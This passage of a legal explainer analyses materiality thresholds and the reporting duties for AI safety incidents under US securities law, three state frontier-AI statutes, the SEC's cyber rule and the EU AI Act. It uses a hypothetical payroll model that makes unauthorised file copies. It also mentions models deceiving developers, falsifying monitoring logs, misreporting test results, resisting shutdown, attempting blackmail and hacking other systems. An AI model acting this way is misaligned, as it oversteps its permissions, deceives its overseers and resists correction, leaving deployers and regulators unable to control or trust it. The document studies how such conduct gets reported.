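# Materiality in the Duty to Disclose AI Safety Incidents

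## What materiality means in a duty to disclose

A duty to disclose is an obligation, under a law or contract, to tell someone a fact. Most such duties cover only facts that meet a threshold of importance, called materiality. A fact is material if it matters enough to a specified kind of person that whoever holds it must disclose it. In artificial intelligence, these duties appear in statutes, regulations and contracts between companies that build AI models and organisations that use them. The company that learns of a safety problem is usually the first to judge whether it is material.

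In a hypothetical case, a provider supplies its language model to a deployer, a payroll bureau, which runs it unattended every night over the salary and bank details of 40,000 employees. In tests, the provider's engineers find that in 3 of 2,000 long sessions the model copied files into a folder it had no permission to use. Because the fault is rare, few customers run such long sessions, and nobody has complained, the engineers rate it as minor and put a fix into the next release, eight weeks away. But the bureau runs 200 long sessions a night. At the rate seen in the tests, it should expect an unauthorized copy about every third night, and about 17 before the fix arrives. Its managers would cut the model's access the same day if they knew, but the provider does not tell them. The contract requires it to report only "material" safety incidents, and its staff have decided in good faith that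 this is not one.

The engineers have a finding, which is anything a provider learns about a model's unsafe behaviour, in testing or in use, whether or not harm followed. An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or acted outside its authorised limits, as the model will do when it makes its first stray copy on the bureau's own system. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, such as the model trying to copy the file and being blocked by the bureau's permission settings. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, instead count near misses as a kind of incident, and they separate both from "issues", the conditions in a system that make an incident possible. They also observed that no consensus definition of an AI incident had emerged by July 2025. In their terms the engineers have found an issue,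 so a duty to report "incidents" might not cover it, however important it is.

### The parts of the duty

Suppose the bureau's contract says, "Provider will notify Customer within 72 hours after Provider determines that a material safety incident has occurred." The drafter made eight choices in writing that sentence, two of them by omission.

| Part | What the drafter settles | In the sample sentence |
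|---|---|---|
| Covered event | Which kinds of occurrence can fall under the duty | A "safety incident" that "has occurred"; a test finding may fall outside |
| Threshold | How serious the event must be | "Material", without naming the person to whom it must matter |
| Decider | Who determines that the event passes the threshold | The provider |
| State of knowledge | Whether suspicion, knowledge or a formal conclusion brings the duty into force | A finished determination |
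| Clock | When time starts to run, and for how long | 72 hours from the determination, whenever the discovery was |
| Recipient | Who must receive the notice | The customer, but not the employees whose data are at stake |
| Content | What the notice must contain | Left open |
| Penalty | What follows from silence or delay | Left open, so the customer has only the ordinary remedies for breach of contract |

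The words "after Provider determines" fill three of these rows. If the provider never finishes its assessment, the 72-hour period never begins, and the bureau would struggle to prove a breach that depends on whether the provider reached a conclusion internally. Shortening the period to 24 hours would not help the bureau in the example.

A drafter can also avoid judgements of importance by using objective triggers. The rule lists checkable events, such as any write outside the authorised folder, that the provider must report whether or not it considers them important. American securities law uses both methods in Form 8-K, which public companies file to announce significant events, generally within four business days. Some events, such as a bankruptcy, trigger a filing automatically, while others, including cybersecurity incidents, require one only if the company judges them material (Strauss,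 O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025, *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*).

### Where the word comes from

The modern American definition of materiality comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976). National Industries had bought 34% of TSC and placed five nominees on its ten-member board. The two companies then sent TSC's shareholders a proxy statement, the document management uses to ask shareholders for their votes, and recommended that TSC sell all its assets to National. Northway, a shareholder, sued because the statement did not mention that National's president chaired TSC's board. The statement also did not mention that the investment bank behind a favourable opinion on the price had valued part of the payment, warrants to buy National stock, at about $3.50 each when the market price was $5.25.

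Under the Supreme Court's test, a missing fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important when deciding how to vote. The appeals court had asked whether a reasonable shareholder *might* consider the fact important, which the Supreme Court thought let in mere possibilities. The Court also worded the test as a substantial likelihood that the reasonable investor would have seen the fact as significantly altering the "total mix" of information available. The test does not require proof that the shareholder would have voted differently.

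The Court considered the missing chairmanship as part of the total mix of information. Because the proxy statement already prominently disclosed National's 34% stake and its five nominees, the Court declined to hold that the omission was material as a matter of law. It did the same with the other omissions and sent the case back. Similarly, a finding about an AI system can be material to a deployer who has had no other warning of a fault and immaterial to one who has already read a full description of it.

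The Court weighed two conflicting considerations. Because management controls what goes into the proxy statement, judges should resolve doubts in favour of the shareholders the rule protects. But if companies face liability for minor omissions, managers will protect themselves by burying shareholders in "an avalanche of trivial information". Anyone who sets a threshold for AI findings faces the same trade-off, though a deployer, unlike scattered shareholders, can specify in its contract which minor findings it does not want to receive.

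*TSC* concerned facts that already existed. Safety findings are often about things that may or may not happen, and the leading case on those is *Basic Inc. v. Levinson* (1988). Combustion Engineering had been talking to Basic Incorporated about a merger since September 1976. Basic publicly denied any negotiations three times, and in December 1978 its board endorsed an offer of $46 a share. Shareholders who had sold in the meantime sued. The company wanted a clear rule that merger talks become material only once the parties have agreed in principle on price and structure. The Court rejected that rule, reasoning that any test that treats a single fact as always decisive must cover either too much or too little. It instead used the test from an older appeals court ruling, which weighs the probability that the event will happen against its magnitude in light of the whole of the company's activity.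 Board resolutions or instructions to investment bankers bear on the probability of a merger, while the size of the two companies and the premium over the market price bear on its magnitude.

The simplest way to weigh probability against magnitude is to multiply them. If a merger would add $200 million to a company worth $500 million, a 5% chance of it is worth $10 million, or 2% of the company's value, and a 50% chance is worth $100 million, or 20%. The payroll case works the same way, except that the probability is the same for both companies and the magnitude differs. Suppose there is a 2% chance that one of the stray copies reaches an outsider before the fix. For the bureau, worth $20 million, a leak would cost $15 million in claims and lost clients, so the expected loss is $300,000, or 1.5% of its value. For the provider, worth $50 billion, the same leak would cost perhaps $2 million,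 so the expected loss is $40,000, or less than a millionth of its value.

The Court supplied no formula or cut-off. It quoted an advisory committee's view that nobody can translate materiality into numbers, and it left open how its reasoning applies to contingent information other than merger talks. Multiplying the chance by the loss also obscures the bureau's small chance of losing three quarters of its value, which a careful manager would notice.

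*Basic* also rejects two arguments a provider might make for staying quiet. The first is that tentative information misleads people. The Court endorsed an appeals court's reply that this "assumes that investors are nitwits", unable to grasp that mergers can fail. The second is that early disclosure could spoil the deal. The Court answered that a reason for keeping a fact secret does not affect how important the fact is, and belongs to the separate question of whether and when a company must speak. Similarly, publishing an unrepaired weakness in an AI system can help attackers, which is a good reason to restrict who receives a notice or to allow a delay before wider publication, but not to classify the weakness as minor.

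### Statistical and percentage thresholds

Matrixx Initiatives sold Zicam, a cold remedy, and had received reports that users lost their sense of smell. When investors sued over its failure to disclose them, the company argued that such reports cannot be material until there are enough of them to be statistically significant. SCOTUSblog's *Matrixx Initiatives, Inc. v. Siracusano* reports that the Supreme Court unanimously ruled against the company in March 2011. The ABA Journal's *Investor Suit over Disclosure of Zicam Side Effects Gets Green Light* quotes Justice Sotomayor's conclusion, in the Court's opinion, that materiality here "cannot be reduced to a bright-line rule". According to the law firm Simpson Thacher, she drew on *Basic* to reason that a statistical line, like the merger line, would exclude information that investors would otherwise find significant.

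The ruling did not oblige drug makers to publish every complaint. A report that a patient fell ill after taking a drug does not by itself show that the drug was the cause. Materiality requires something more, which can come from "the source, content, and context of the reports", according to the passage quoted in Mondaq's *In Matrixx Initiatives, Inc. v. Siracusano*. If the investors' allegations were true, the context counted heavily against Matrixx. According to the Wisconsin Law Journal (2011), they alleged that the company forecast that revenue would rise by 50% and then by 80% while it held information about a serious risk to its leading product, and that it publicly dismissed the link to loss of smell without having done any study to disprove it. The Court decided only that these allegations were enough for the suit to go on.

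A provider's engineers could easily make Matrixx's argument. Suppose the previous version of the payroll model made no stray copies in 2,000 sessions and the new version made three in the same number. If both versions were equally prone to the fault, all three copies would still come from the new version about one time in eight by chance. That is above the usual threshold of one in twenty, so the difference is not statistically significant, and a rule based on significance would not require the provider to disclose the finding. But the engineers saw the new version make stray copies three times, and whether it is worse than the old one hardly matters to a customer deciding tonight whether to leave it alone with bank details.

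Many accountants treated an error in a company's accounts as immaterial if it came to less than 5%. In *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999), staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, said that falling below this threshold was not enough to make an error immaterial. If a company's errors overstate its net income by 4%, for example, management may not assume they are immaterial on that basis alone. The percentage can serve as a first step, but management must then consider all other relevant factors, including whether the error turns a loss into a profit, hides a missed forecast, puts the company in breach of a loan agreement or raises managers' bonuses. Management must also consider errors together, since several small ones can add up to a material one. A manager who deliberately misstates earnings by just under the threshold presumably believes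 that investors care about the amount.

The bulletin describes how the SEC's staff work and is not a rule of the Commission, but it has lasted. Thomson Reuters' *No Need to Change SEC Guidance on Materiality* (2024) reports that experts who spoke to an SEC committee in the bulletin's 25th year thought it needed no change, although one of them, the former chief accountant Lynn Turner, was its architect and hardly neutral.

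A provider that scores findings for severity, and notifies customers only above a certain score, is in effect using a 5% rule. Under the staff's approach, the provider would keep the score as a first step, then ask whether the finding puts the deployer in breach of its own legal or contractual duties, whether it concerns a function on which the deployer's business depends, and whether several low-scoring findings share one cause. The provider can answer the last question from its own records, but for the other two it needs to know something about the deployer.

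### Important facts that nobody has to disclose

Materiality limits a duty to disclose that some other rule has created, but does not itself create one. According to a footnote in *Basic*, silence is misleading under the main American rule against securities fraud only if the company had a duty to speak. *Key Concepts*, a guide to disclosure requirements, quotes the court in *Gallagher v. Abbott Labs*: "We do not have a system of continuous disclosure." The legal scholar Donald Langevoort (2025) describes the result as a presumptive right to remain silent, and regrets that the Supreme Court created it in a passing remark that was not needed to decide the case.

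The right to stay silent has large consequences when a company knows of a danger. *Disasters and Disclosures* (Langevoort, 2019) studies the suits that investors bring after corporate catastrophes and finds no clear-cut duty to disclose known risks beforehand. Courts ask whether the company had already said enough to make its silence on that risk deceptive. *Matrixx* supports this reading. Justice Sotomayor remarked that companies can control what they have to disclose "by controlling what they say to the market" (HBW Insight, 2011). The company in that case got into trouble because it had made confident forecasts.

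If the payroll bureau's contract contains no duty to notify, the securities rules will not create one just because the finding is important. A provider that has made few promises about safety also has little to correct. Even a tightly drafted definition of "material" has no effect unless there is a duty to disclose.

### An objective standard and the power to decide

The Court in *TSC* called materiality an objective question because it depends on a reasonable investor's view, not the view of the company's managers. It left the final answer to the trier of fact, usually a jury, unless an omission is so obviously important that reasonable minds could not differ. In practice, the managers decide first because they choose what goes into the document, and a jury considers the question only if somebody discovers the omission and sues.

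That review can be slow. TSC's shareholders received their proxy statement in November 1969. The Supreme Court ruled six and a half years later, in June 1976, and still did not settle whether the omissions were material. Investors who want damages can wait that long, but a payroll bureau deciding whether to switch off a model tonight cannot. The bureau may also never learn that it had grounds to sue, because a stray copy of a file can sit unnoticed in the wrong folder, whereas a listed company's concealed trouble tends to show up in its share price eventually.

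A contract can set the standard for materiality separately from who decides whether an incident meets it. If the provider must report any incident that it "considers material", the standard is subjective and the provider applies it, so an honest mistake is not a breach. If the provider must report any incident that "a reasonable customer would consider important", the standard is objective. The provider still applies it first, but the bureau can later prove the provider wrong. A deployer-side definition goes further by letting the deployer decide what is material or by judging materiality from the deployer's position.

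There is a serious argument for leaving the first decision with the company. The SEC staff's bulletin quotes the body that writes American accounting standards, which reports the predominant view that only "those who have all the facts" can properly judge materiality. For a company's own accounts, those people are its management and auditors. In the payroll case, nobody has all the facts. The provider knows that the fault appears in 3 of 2,000 long sessions, and the bureau knows that it runs 200 such sessions a night over bank details. Either would need the other's information to judge whether the fault is material. The provider could ask every customer how it uses the model, which is expensive when there are thousands of them, or it could pass on the raw finding and let each customer work out its own exposure. The second course costs less but sends more notices, many of them to customers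 for whom the fault is irrelevant. This repeats the avalanche problem, but the customers who receive the notices can set up a filter.

### Whose judgement the test imagines

In securities law the reference person is fixed. In *Basic*, the Court refused to vary the standard according to who sues or whether insiders profited. Outside securities law, the drafter has to choose the reference person, and the payroll finding shows how much that choice matters.

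A reasonable investor in the provider would probably not care about the loss of one payroll client, which is negligible for a company worth $50 billion, but would care if the fault threatened a whole product line. Strauss and colleagues want to base AI disclosure on what such an investor would care about, with a duty to report events such as systematic model failures, major outages and errors that the company must put right for many customers. Courts and companies already know this test. However, it would exclude most near misses, and when the proposal was written in October 2025, it could not have applied to OpenAI or Anthropic, which as private companies had no continuing duty to report to the public. Listed companies' voluntary disclosures are not encouraging either. The team examined 7,856 AI-related Form 8-K filings made between November 2022 and September 2025 and found that they dealt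 almost exclusively with commercial ventures and financial results. The count alone doesn't show whether companies had few material incidents or were reluctant to report them.

Under a reasonable-customer test, a finding is material if it would change how the customer uses the product. The finding plainly would change how the bureau uses the model, but not how a florist uses the same model to write greeting cards. "A reasonable customer" is therefore still too vague, and a clause has to specify a reasonable customer in the particular deployer's position, or at least describe the kind of use.

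What counts as material to a regulator depends on the regulator's purpose. Wei and Heim distinguish two aims of incident reporting, learning from failures and holding companies to account, and observe that few systems achieve both, because the prospect of a fine discourages the candid reports that others could learn from. An agency that wants to assign blame can wait for harm to occur before requiring a report, but one that wants to learn has reason to ask for the test finding and every blocked copy, since no single deployer can see that the same small fault has occurred at 300 of them.

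The 40,000 employees hold no shares in the provider and have signed no contract with it. The nearest parallel in Wei and Heim is agricultural pesticides, which can harm consumers far down the chain from the farmer who bought them. Doctors, poison control centres and state governments all take part in reporting for pesticides. An employee could do nothing with the news that a model had misplaced files in a laboratory. The important fact for her is whether her own bank details have left the bureau, because she could then change her account the same afternoon.

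## Which incidents United States law makes reportable, and who decides

In the United States, the payroll provider's duty to report a safety problem to a public authority would come mostly from state law. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a statute requiring developers of the most powerful models to report a "critical safety incident", and the three statutes define that term in almost the same words. Companies with publicly traded shares are also subject to a federal rule on cybersecurity incidents. Under each law, the company itself first decides whether an event counts, but the laws differ in how long it can take to decide.

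### Who must report in California

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, became law on 29 September 2025. Its text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), places the duty to report on every "frontier developer", meaning a company that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning.

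A frontier developer is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates had combined revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report incidents, but the act penalizes only large ones for failing to do so. The payroll bureau would have no duty to report, even if it fine-tuned the provider's model on its own forms, because it would have used far less than that amount of computing power.

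### The four limbs of the definition

An event is a critical safety incident if it fits any one of four descriptions, or limbs:

- Weights: someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine what the model does), or alters or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
- Mass harm: harm results from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
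- Loss of control: loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- Deception: a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a manner that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

The provisions on weights and loss of control apply only if at least one person is killed or physically injured. If thieves copied the weights of the most capable model in California but nobody was hurt, the developer would not have to report the theft under the weights provision. The legislature could have written a wider version, since the part of the same act that protects employees who raise concerns also counts damage to property. A model that escaped its test environment and broke into other companies' computers would not be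 reportable under the loss-of-control provision unless someone was killed or injured.

Deception is the only limb that can apply before anyone comes to harm, so it is the only one under which a near miss or a test finding could be reportable. The model must deceive its developer, so a model that misled the payroll bureau would not qualify. The exception for evaluations covers only those designed to elicit deception, so a model that hid its tracks from its developer during a test of hacking skill could still meet the limb. The text does not extend the exception to every safety evaluation, though the developer would probably argue that they all exist to bring out bad behaviour.

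### Catastrophic risk

The mass-harm and deception limbs both depend on the definition of catastrophic risk. This is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer, by working on, using or deploying a frontier model, will "materially contribute" to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The model must also do at least one of three things in that incident: give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evade the control of its developer or user; or act without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or to a crime such as murder, assault, extortion or theft.

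The act excludes risks from information already publicly available in similar form and risks from lawful activity of the federal government. It also excludes harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model "did not materially contribute" to the harm. A fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as a loss of property.

These thresholds can exclude very serious events. If an AI agent stole $900 million from bank customers without injuring anyone, the theft would fall below the $1 billion line. Twenty separate thefts of $100 million each by AI agents would total $2 billion, but no single incident would reach the line. Under the SEC staff's bulletin on accounting errors, managers should consider small errors together, whereas the words "single incident" rule out adding separate losses together. Excluding share value also departs from securities law. An incident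 that wiped $5 billion off a developer's market value would plainly matter to a reasonable investor, but that loss would not count toward making the incident critical in California.

It is also unclear how much harm the mass-harm limb requires. If a model's conduct carried a foreseeable risk of killing 60 people but killed two, a developer could argue that the catastrophic risk never materialized. A regulator could answer that the limb requires only "harm" resulting from the risk. In many such cases the deaths would be reportable anyway as a loss of control.

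### Five uses of "material"

The act defines "property" and "model weight" but not "material". In five places, "material" or "materially" affects how the act treats safety incidents and statements about risk.

| Wording | Where it appears | What the developer must judge |
|---|---|---|
| "foreseeable and material risk" | Definition of catastrophic risk | How probable a disaster must be before the risk counts |
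| "materially contribute" | Definition of catastrophic risk | How large a part the model must play in causing it |
| "did not materially contribute" | Exclusion for harm caused with other software | How small a part lets the model off |
| "materially increased catastrophic risk" | Deception limb | How far the risk must rise |
| "materially false or misleading" | Ban on false statements | How important the falsehood must be |

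SB 53 does not judge materiality from the viewpoint of a particular person, as securities law does with the reasonable investor. In the first four uses, "material" means something closer to "substantial", and the act does not say how much is enough.

*Basic* weighs an event's probability and magnitude. SB 53 sets the magnitude at more than 50 casualties or more than $1 billion in damage but leaves the probability open. Suppose a developer estimates a 1 in 100,000 chance per year that its model will cause such a disaster, then finds that the model has been falsifying its monitoring records and raises the estimate to 1 in 10,000. The risk is ten times higher, which sounds like a material increase, but the chance of avoiding a disaster in the coming year is still 99.99%. The act does not settle whether the relative or the absolute change matters, and the developer supplies both estimates.

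Read in full, the deception provision applies only if there has been a material increase in a material risk of a material contribution to mass harm. In its findings, the legislature called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". Death and bodily injury are fairly close to objective triggers, because outsiders can usually check them. The deception provision is the only one that could give the state early warning, but it depends on three judgements of degree, and the company whose model misbehaved makes all of them first.

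Models sometimes give false accounts of their own work, for example by reporting that a test passed when it did not. Without the qualifier, every such case that touched a developer's monitoring could require a filing, and the state's emergency office would receive too many trivial reports. The legislature could instead have limited the volume with a checkable condition, such as whether the model altered a log or disabled a monitor.

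The payroll finding meets none of SB 53's four definitions of a reportable incident. The stray copies involve no theft of weights and no injury, the model has not deceived its developer, and the $15 million leak is far below the $1 billion threshold. The provider can therefore comply with the law without telling anyone about the finding.

### Discovery, confidentiality and false statements

A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of "discovering" it. The report form must have fields for the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. The developer may amend its report later, so incomplete information is a weak excuse for waiting. If it discovers that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must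 tell an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency, within 24 hours.

The act does not define "discovering". A developer could say that it discovers a critical safety incident only once it concludes that the event meets the definition, so the 15 days would start after its internal review. Under the stricter reading, it discovers the incident when its staff learn what happened, whatever they call it. The first reading would leave California's developers with no deadline for making a determination, like the payroll provider under its contract.

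Large developers must also publish a safety framework, a document describing how they manage catastrophic risk, including how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. The act penalizes them for breaking their own frameworks. For example, if a framework promises that a senior committee will review every case of suspected deception within five days, the attorney general can sue over a skipped review without proving that the incident was reportable. However, the developer writes the framework and can make its promises vague.

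Reports go to the state and stay mostly within government. The act exempts them from California's public records law. The attorney general and the Office of Emergency Services may pass them to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies or the federal government, after considering trade secrets and security. From January 2027 the office must produce a yearly report of anonymized, aggregated incidents. So a dangerous event can be reportable but confidential, and a deployer using the affected model may learn nothing from the process. The payroll bureau could report an incident itself, because the office must also accept reports from the public, though it is required to review only those from developers.

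SB 53 also bars frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading" statement about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers may not mislead people about their compliance with their own frameworks. The ban does not apply to a statement that was both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. A spokesperson might announce in good faith that no model has ever tampered with the company's monitoring, while an engineering team has logs of three cases. The company would still have to show that it was reasonable to make such a sweeping claim without asking the engineers. As under the securities rules, a company that said nothing would not breach this ban.

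### New York's second trigger

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to a note in New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026). The bill, reproduced in the Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, shares California's four categories of reportable incident, definition of catastrophic risk, and thresholds for computing power and revenue. It applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, and it exempts accredited colleges in the state when they do academic research. Reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services.

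Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version of New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 and the final one on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act's nested definitions are easy to confuse. Wiley's summary applies the words about "materially increased catastrophic risk" to the part of the catastrophic-risk definition that concerns evading control, where the statute has no such condition. A compliance team working from the summary would apply too high a threshold.

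The main difference from California is the timing of the report. A frontier developer must report within 72 hours of either determining that a critical safety incident has occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. The company controls when it makes a determination, but an outsider can use its records to reconstruct when it had enough information for a reasonable belief.

Suppose that at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027 a developer's engineers read logs showing that a model altered its own monitoring records during routine coding work. A review committee meets on 22 March and concludes that this was a critical safety incident. If only the committee's determination counted, the report would be due on 25 March. If the logs were already enough to support a reasonable belief, the report was due at 9 a.m. on 4 March, and the committee's later meeting would not excuse the delay.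 In California, the deadline would be 16 March or 6 April, depending on what "discovering" means.

Under the second trigger, the developer still judges materiality. It could concede that the logs showed deception but argue that only the committee's analysis showed a material increase in catastrophic risk. A court would then ask what a reasonable person would have believed from the facts on 1 March, which is a harder question for the developer than whether it had finished deliberating. A developer can also delay reporting by not investigating, since the reporting period starts only when it learns the relevant facts.

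Because the act joins the two triggers with "or" and does not specify that the earlier deadline governs, a developer might claim that it complies by meeting either. That reading would make the second trigger almost pointless, because a company could always wait for its own determination. Courts tend to avoid readings that leave part of a statute without effect. Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, described the duty in December 2025 as running only from the determination. A contract that copies New York's deadline can avoid the ambiguity by including both triggers and adding "whichever is earlier".

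New York also tries to make developers less afraid to report incidents by letting those that do still argue that another person or factor was responsible for the harm. The new office can make rules, which Wiley notes may require further reporting or publication after an incident. California's yearly review of definitions covers which models and developers the act should apply to, but not which incidents they must report.

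### Illinois and the size of the fines

Illinois became the third state with such a law when Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The law also takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Illinois General Assembly's enrolled text, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, repeats the four limbs and the definition of catastrophic risk without substantive change. A developer that has adapted its procedures to California's definition can therefore use them in all three states, including its reading of "material".

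In Illinois, the 72 hours run only from the moment the developer knows enough to support a reasonable belief that a critical safety incident has occurred. Using one trigger avoids the argument over how to read two triggers joined by "or". Little is lost by dropping the other trigger, the company's own determination that an incident has occurred, since a company that has made one will nearly always have already had grounds for a reasonable belief. Reports go to the state's emergency management agency and directly to its attorney general, who can sue. New York and Illinois both have California's 24-hour rule for imminent danger. From 2028, Illinois will also require yearly independent audits of large developers.

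In all three states, only the attorney general can sue for the civil penalty, and only against a large developer. California's limit is $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois allow up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York's limits were $10 million and $30 million before the amendment, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Anthropic reported revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. At that rate, $1 million is about 16 minutes of revenue and $3 million about 48 minutes. A public lawsuit would probably hurt such a company more than the fine, but only if the attorney general found out about the unreported incident. New York and Illinois expressly create no right for private parties to sue over violations, so a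 deployer harmed by a provider's failure to disclose an incident would need another legal claim.

### The four-day rule for listed companies

Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, which the SEC added in 2023, requires public companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of determining that it is material to investors. A CNA explainer published on 16 September 2026 still described the rule this way. The filing must cover the incident's nature, scope and timing, and its likely effect on the company's business and finances. It is public, so a deployer can read it.

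The filing deadline runs from the company's own determination that the incident is material, as in the payroll contract. To limit delay, the rule requires the company to make that determination "without unreasonable delay" after it discovers the incident, so a company that postponed its materiality meeting for a month to avoid a filing would breach the rule. But the rule sets no number of days for the determination, and the company can point to real work, such as finding out which files an intruder took. New York's reasonable-belief trigger is stricter because the 72 hours run while the investigation continues.

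Item 1.05 defines a cybersecurity incident as one that endangers information systems the company owns or uses, so a developer whose model damages someone else's systems may have nothing to report. In the payroll case, the decision could fall to the customer. If the bureau were a listed company and a stray copy exposed bank details on systems it used, the bureau would have to judge whether a $15 million loss was material to its investors. A loss that size would clearly be material for a company worth $20 million. The bureau would need facts from the provider to make that judgement, but Item 1.05 does not oblige the provider to supply them.

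Strauss and colleagues credit the rule, together with active enforcement, with making cyber disclosures faster and easier to compare. They also explain why the best-known AI companies could stay outside it for so long. Until 2012, a company generally had to register with the SEC once it had 500 shareholders of record. The JOBS Act raised the limit to 2,000, or 500 who are not accredited (wealthy or professional) investors, and excluded employees who received shares as pay from the count. A special-purpose vehicle that pools many investors' money counts as one shareholder. Private companies can still be liable for fraud.

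### Anthropic's prospectus

Alphabet and Meta are listed companies and already have this duty. Anthropic took a step towards it on 26 October 2026 by filing an S-1, the registration statement for a first sale of shares to the public. Its duty to file Forms 8-K, including under Item 1.05, will begin only once the SEC declares the registration effective. The same will hold for OpenAI if it lists.

Anthropic's S-1 discusses safety at length. Risk factors take up 93 of its 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's filing, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Anthropic tells investors that "a significant safety incident involving any frontier AI could trigger broad reputational damage" to the industry, even if its own models were not involved. The company also warns of models that resist shutdown, attempt blackmail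 or gain access to third-party systems, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Jay Ritter, a specialist in share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS that companies going public commonly list a wide range of risks.

Risk factors describe what might happen to a shareholder's investment rather than report particular events, and listing a risk does not oblige Anthropic to notify customers when it occurs. The focus on investors also affects what the filing covers. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that it has little on the risks to everyone else, and wants AI companies to publish a second prospectus for the public. thezvi thinks that even for investors the filing plays down the danger.

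Anthropic's S-1 gives readers something to check against later events. CNA notes that Anthropic had already reported that some Claude models hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Hindustan Times, the S-1 cites the recent cybersecurity incidents as an example of what autonomous AI can do. If the company had described such access only as a future possibility, investors could have argued that the warning was misleading. Securities law applies to a safety incident here because of what the company chose to discuss, as it did in *Matrixx*.

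### What no federal law requires

No federal statute requires AI developers to report dangerous model behaviour they discover. According to CNA's explainer, the gap is widest in testing, where a company that finds something alarming may have no clear duty to disclose it if there is no data breach, investor impact, consumer harm or industry-specific rule. Members of Congress have introduced bills to change this. California, New York and Illinois would each let a developer meet the state's incident-reporting duty by following a designated equivalent federal rule, but no such rule exists yet.

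General laws cover some of the consequences. All 50 states require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain types of personal information, and federal statutes add duties in industries such as health care and finance. These laws are more useful to the payroll bureau's 40,000 employees than SB 53 because they depend on the type of data exposed, not on whether 50 people might die. However, they usually help only after the data has leaked. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that conceals known security weaknesses or makes false claims about its safeguards, but it must first learn of the weakness.

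Colorado's 2024 act on artificial intelligence came closer to what a deployer needs. It covered "high-risk" systems, which help make decisions about matters such as jobs, loans or housing. A developer had to tell the attorney general and all known deployers within 90 days of learning, from its own testing or a deployer's credible report, that such a system had caused discrimination or was reasonably likely to have done so. The duty covered only discrimination, so the stray payroll copies would have fallen outside it. Colorado rewrote the act in 2026, and a deployer should confirm that the current text keeps the duty before relying on it.

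| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | SEC Form 8-K, Item 1.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covered firms | Frontier developers (over 10^26 operations) | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Frontier developers (over 10^26 operations) | Companies that report to the SEC |
| Threshold | Critical safety incident (four limbs) | Same four limbs | Same four limbs | Cybersecurity incident material to investors |
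| First decider | The developer | The developer | The developer | The company |
| Clock starts | On "discovering" the incident | On a determination, or on facts supporting a reasonable belief | On facts supporting a reasonable belief | On the company's determination, made without unreasonable delay |
| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if danger to life is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if danger to life is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if danger to life is imminent | Four business days |
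| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | Office in the Department of Financial Services, in confidence | Emergency management agency and attorney general, in confidence | The public |
| Maximum penalty for not reporting | $1 million per violation, large developers only | $1 million, then $3 million, large developers only | $1 million, then $3 million, large developers only | No fixed sum in the item; SEC enforcement |

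## Which incidents European Union law makes reportable, and who decides

The European Union's AI Act contains two duties to report a "serious incident". One will require providers of high-risk AI systems to report to national authorities, from December 2027 at the earliest. The other already requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. Both cover much smaller harms than the American state laws, but the provider still decides first whether an incident is reportable.

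### The definition of a serious incident

Whether an AI system is high-risk depends on what people use it for. National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* describes two groups of high-risk systems: safety components of regulated products such as medical devices, and systems for sensitive purposes such as recruitment, managing workers, credit scoring and policing. A model that calculates wages from hours and agreed rates probably falls outside both. Software that the payroll bureau bought to set bonuses by assessing each employee's performance would probably be high-risk.

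Article 3(49) counts an incident or a malfunction as serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to any of four outcomes:

- the death of a person, or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure;
- the infringement of obligations under EU law intended to protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

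The definition sets no minimum number of victims or sum of money, whereas California's thresholds are 50 casualties or $1 billion. But the harm must have happened. The three stray copies that the payroll provider found in 2,000 test sessions caused no harm, so they would not be a serious incident even in a high-risk system, and neither would a copy that the bureau's permission settings blocked.

### How the Commission reads the definition

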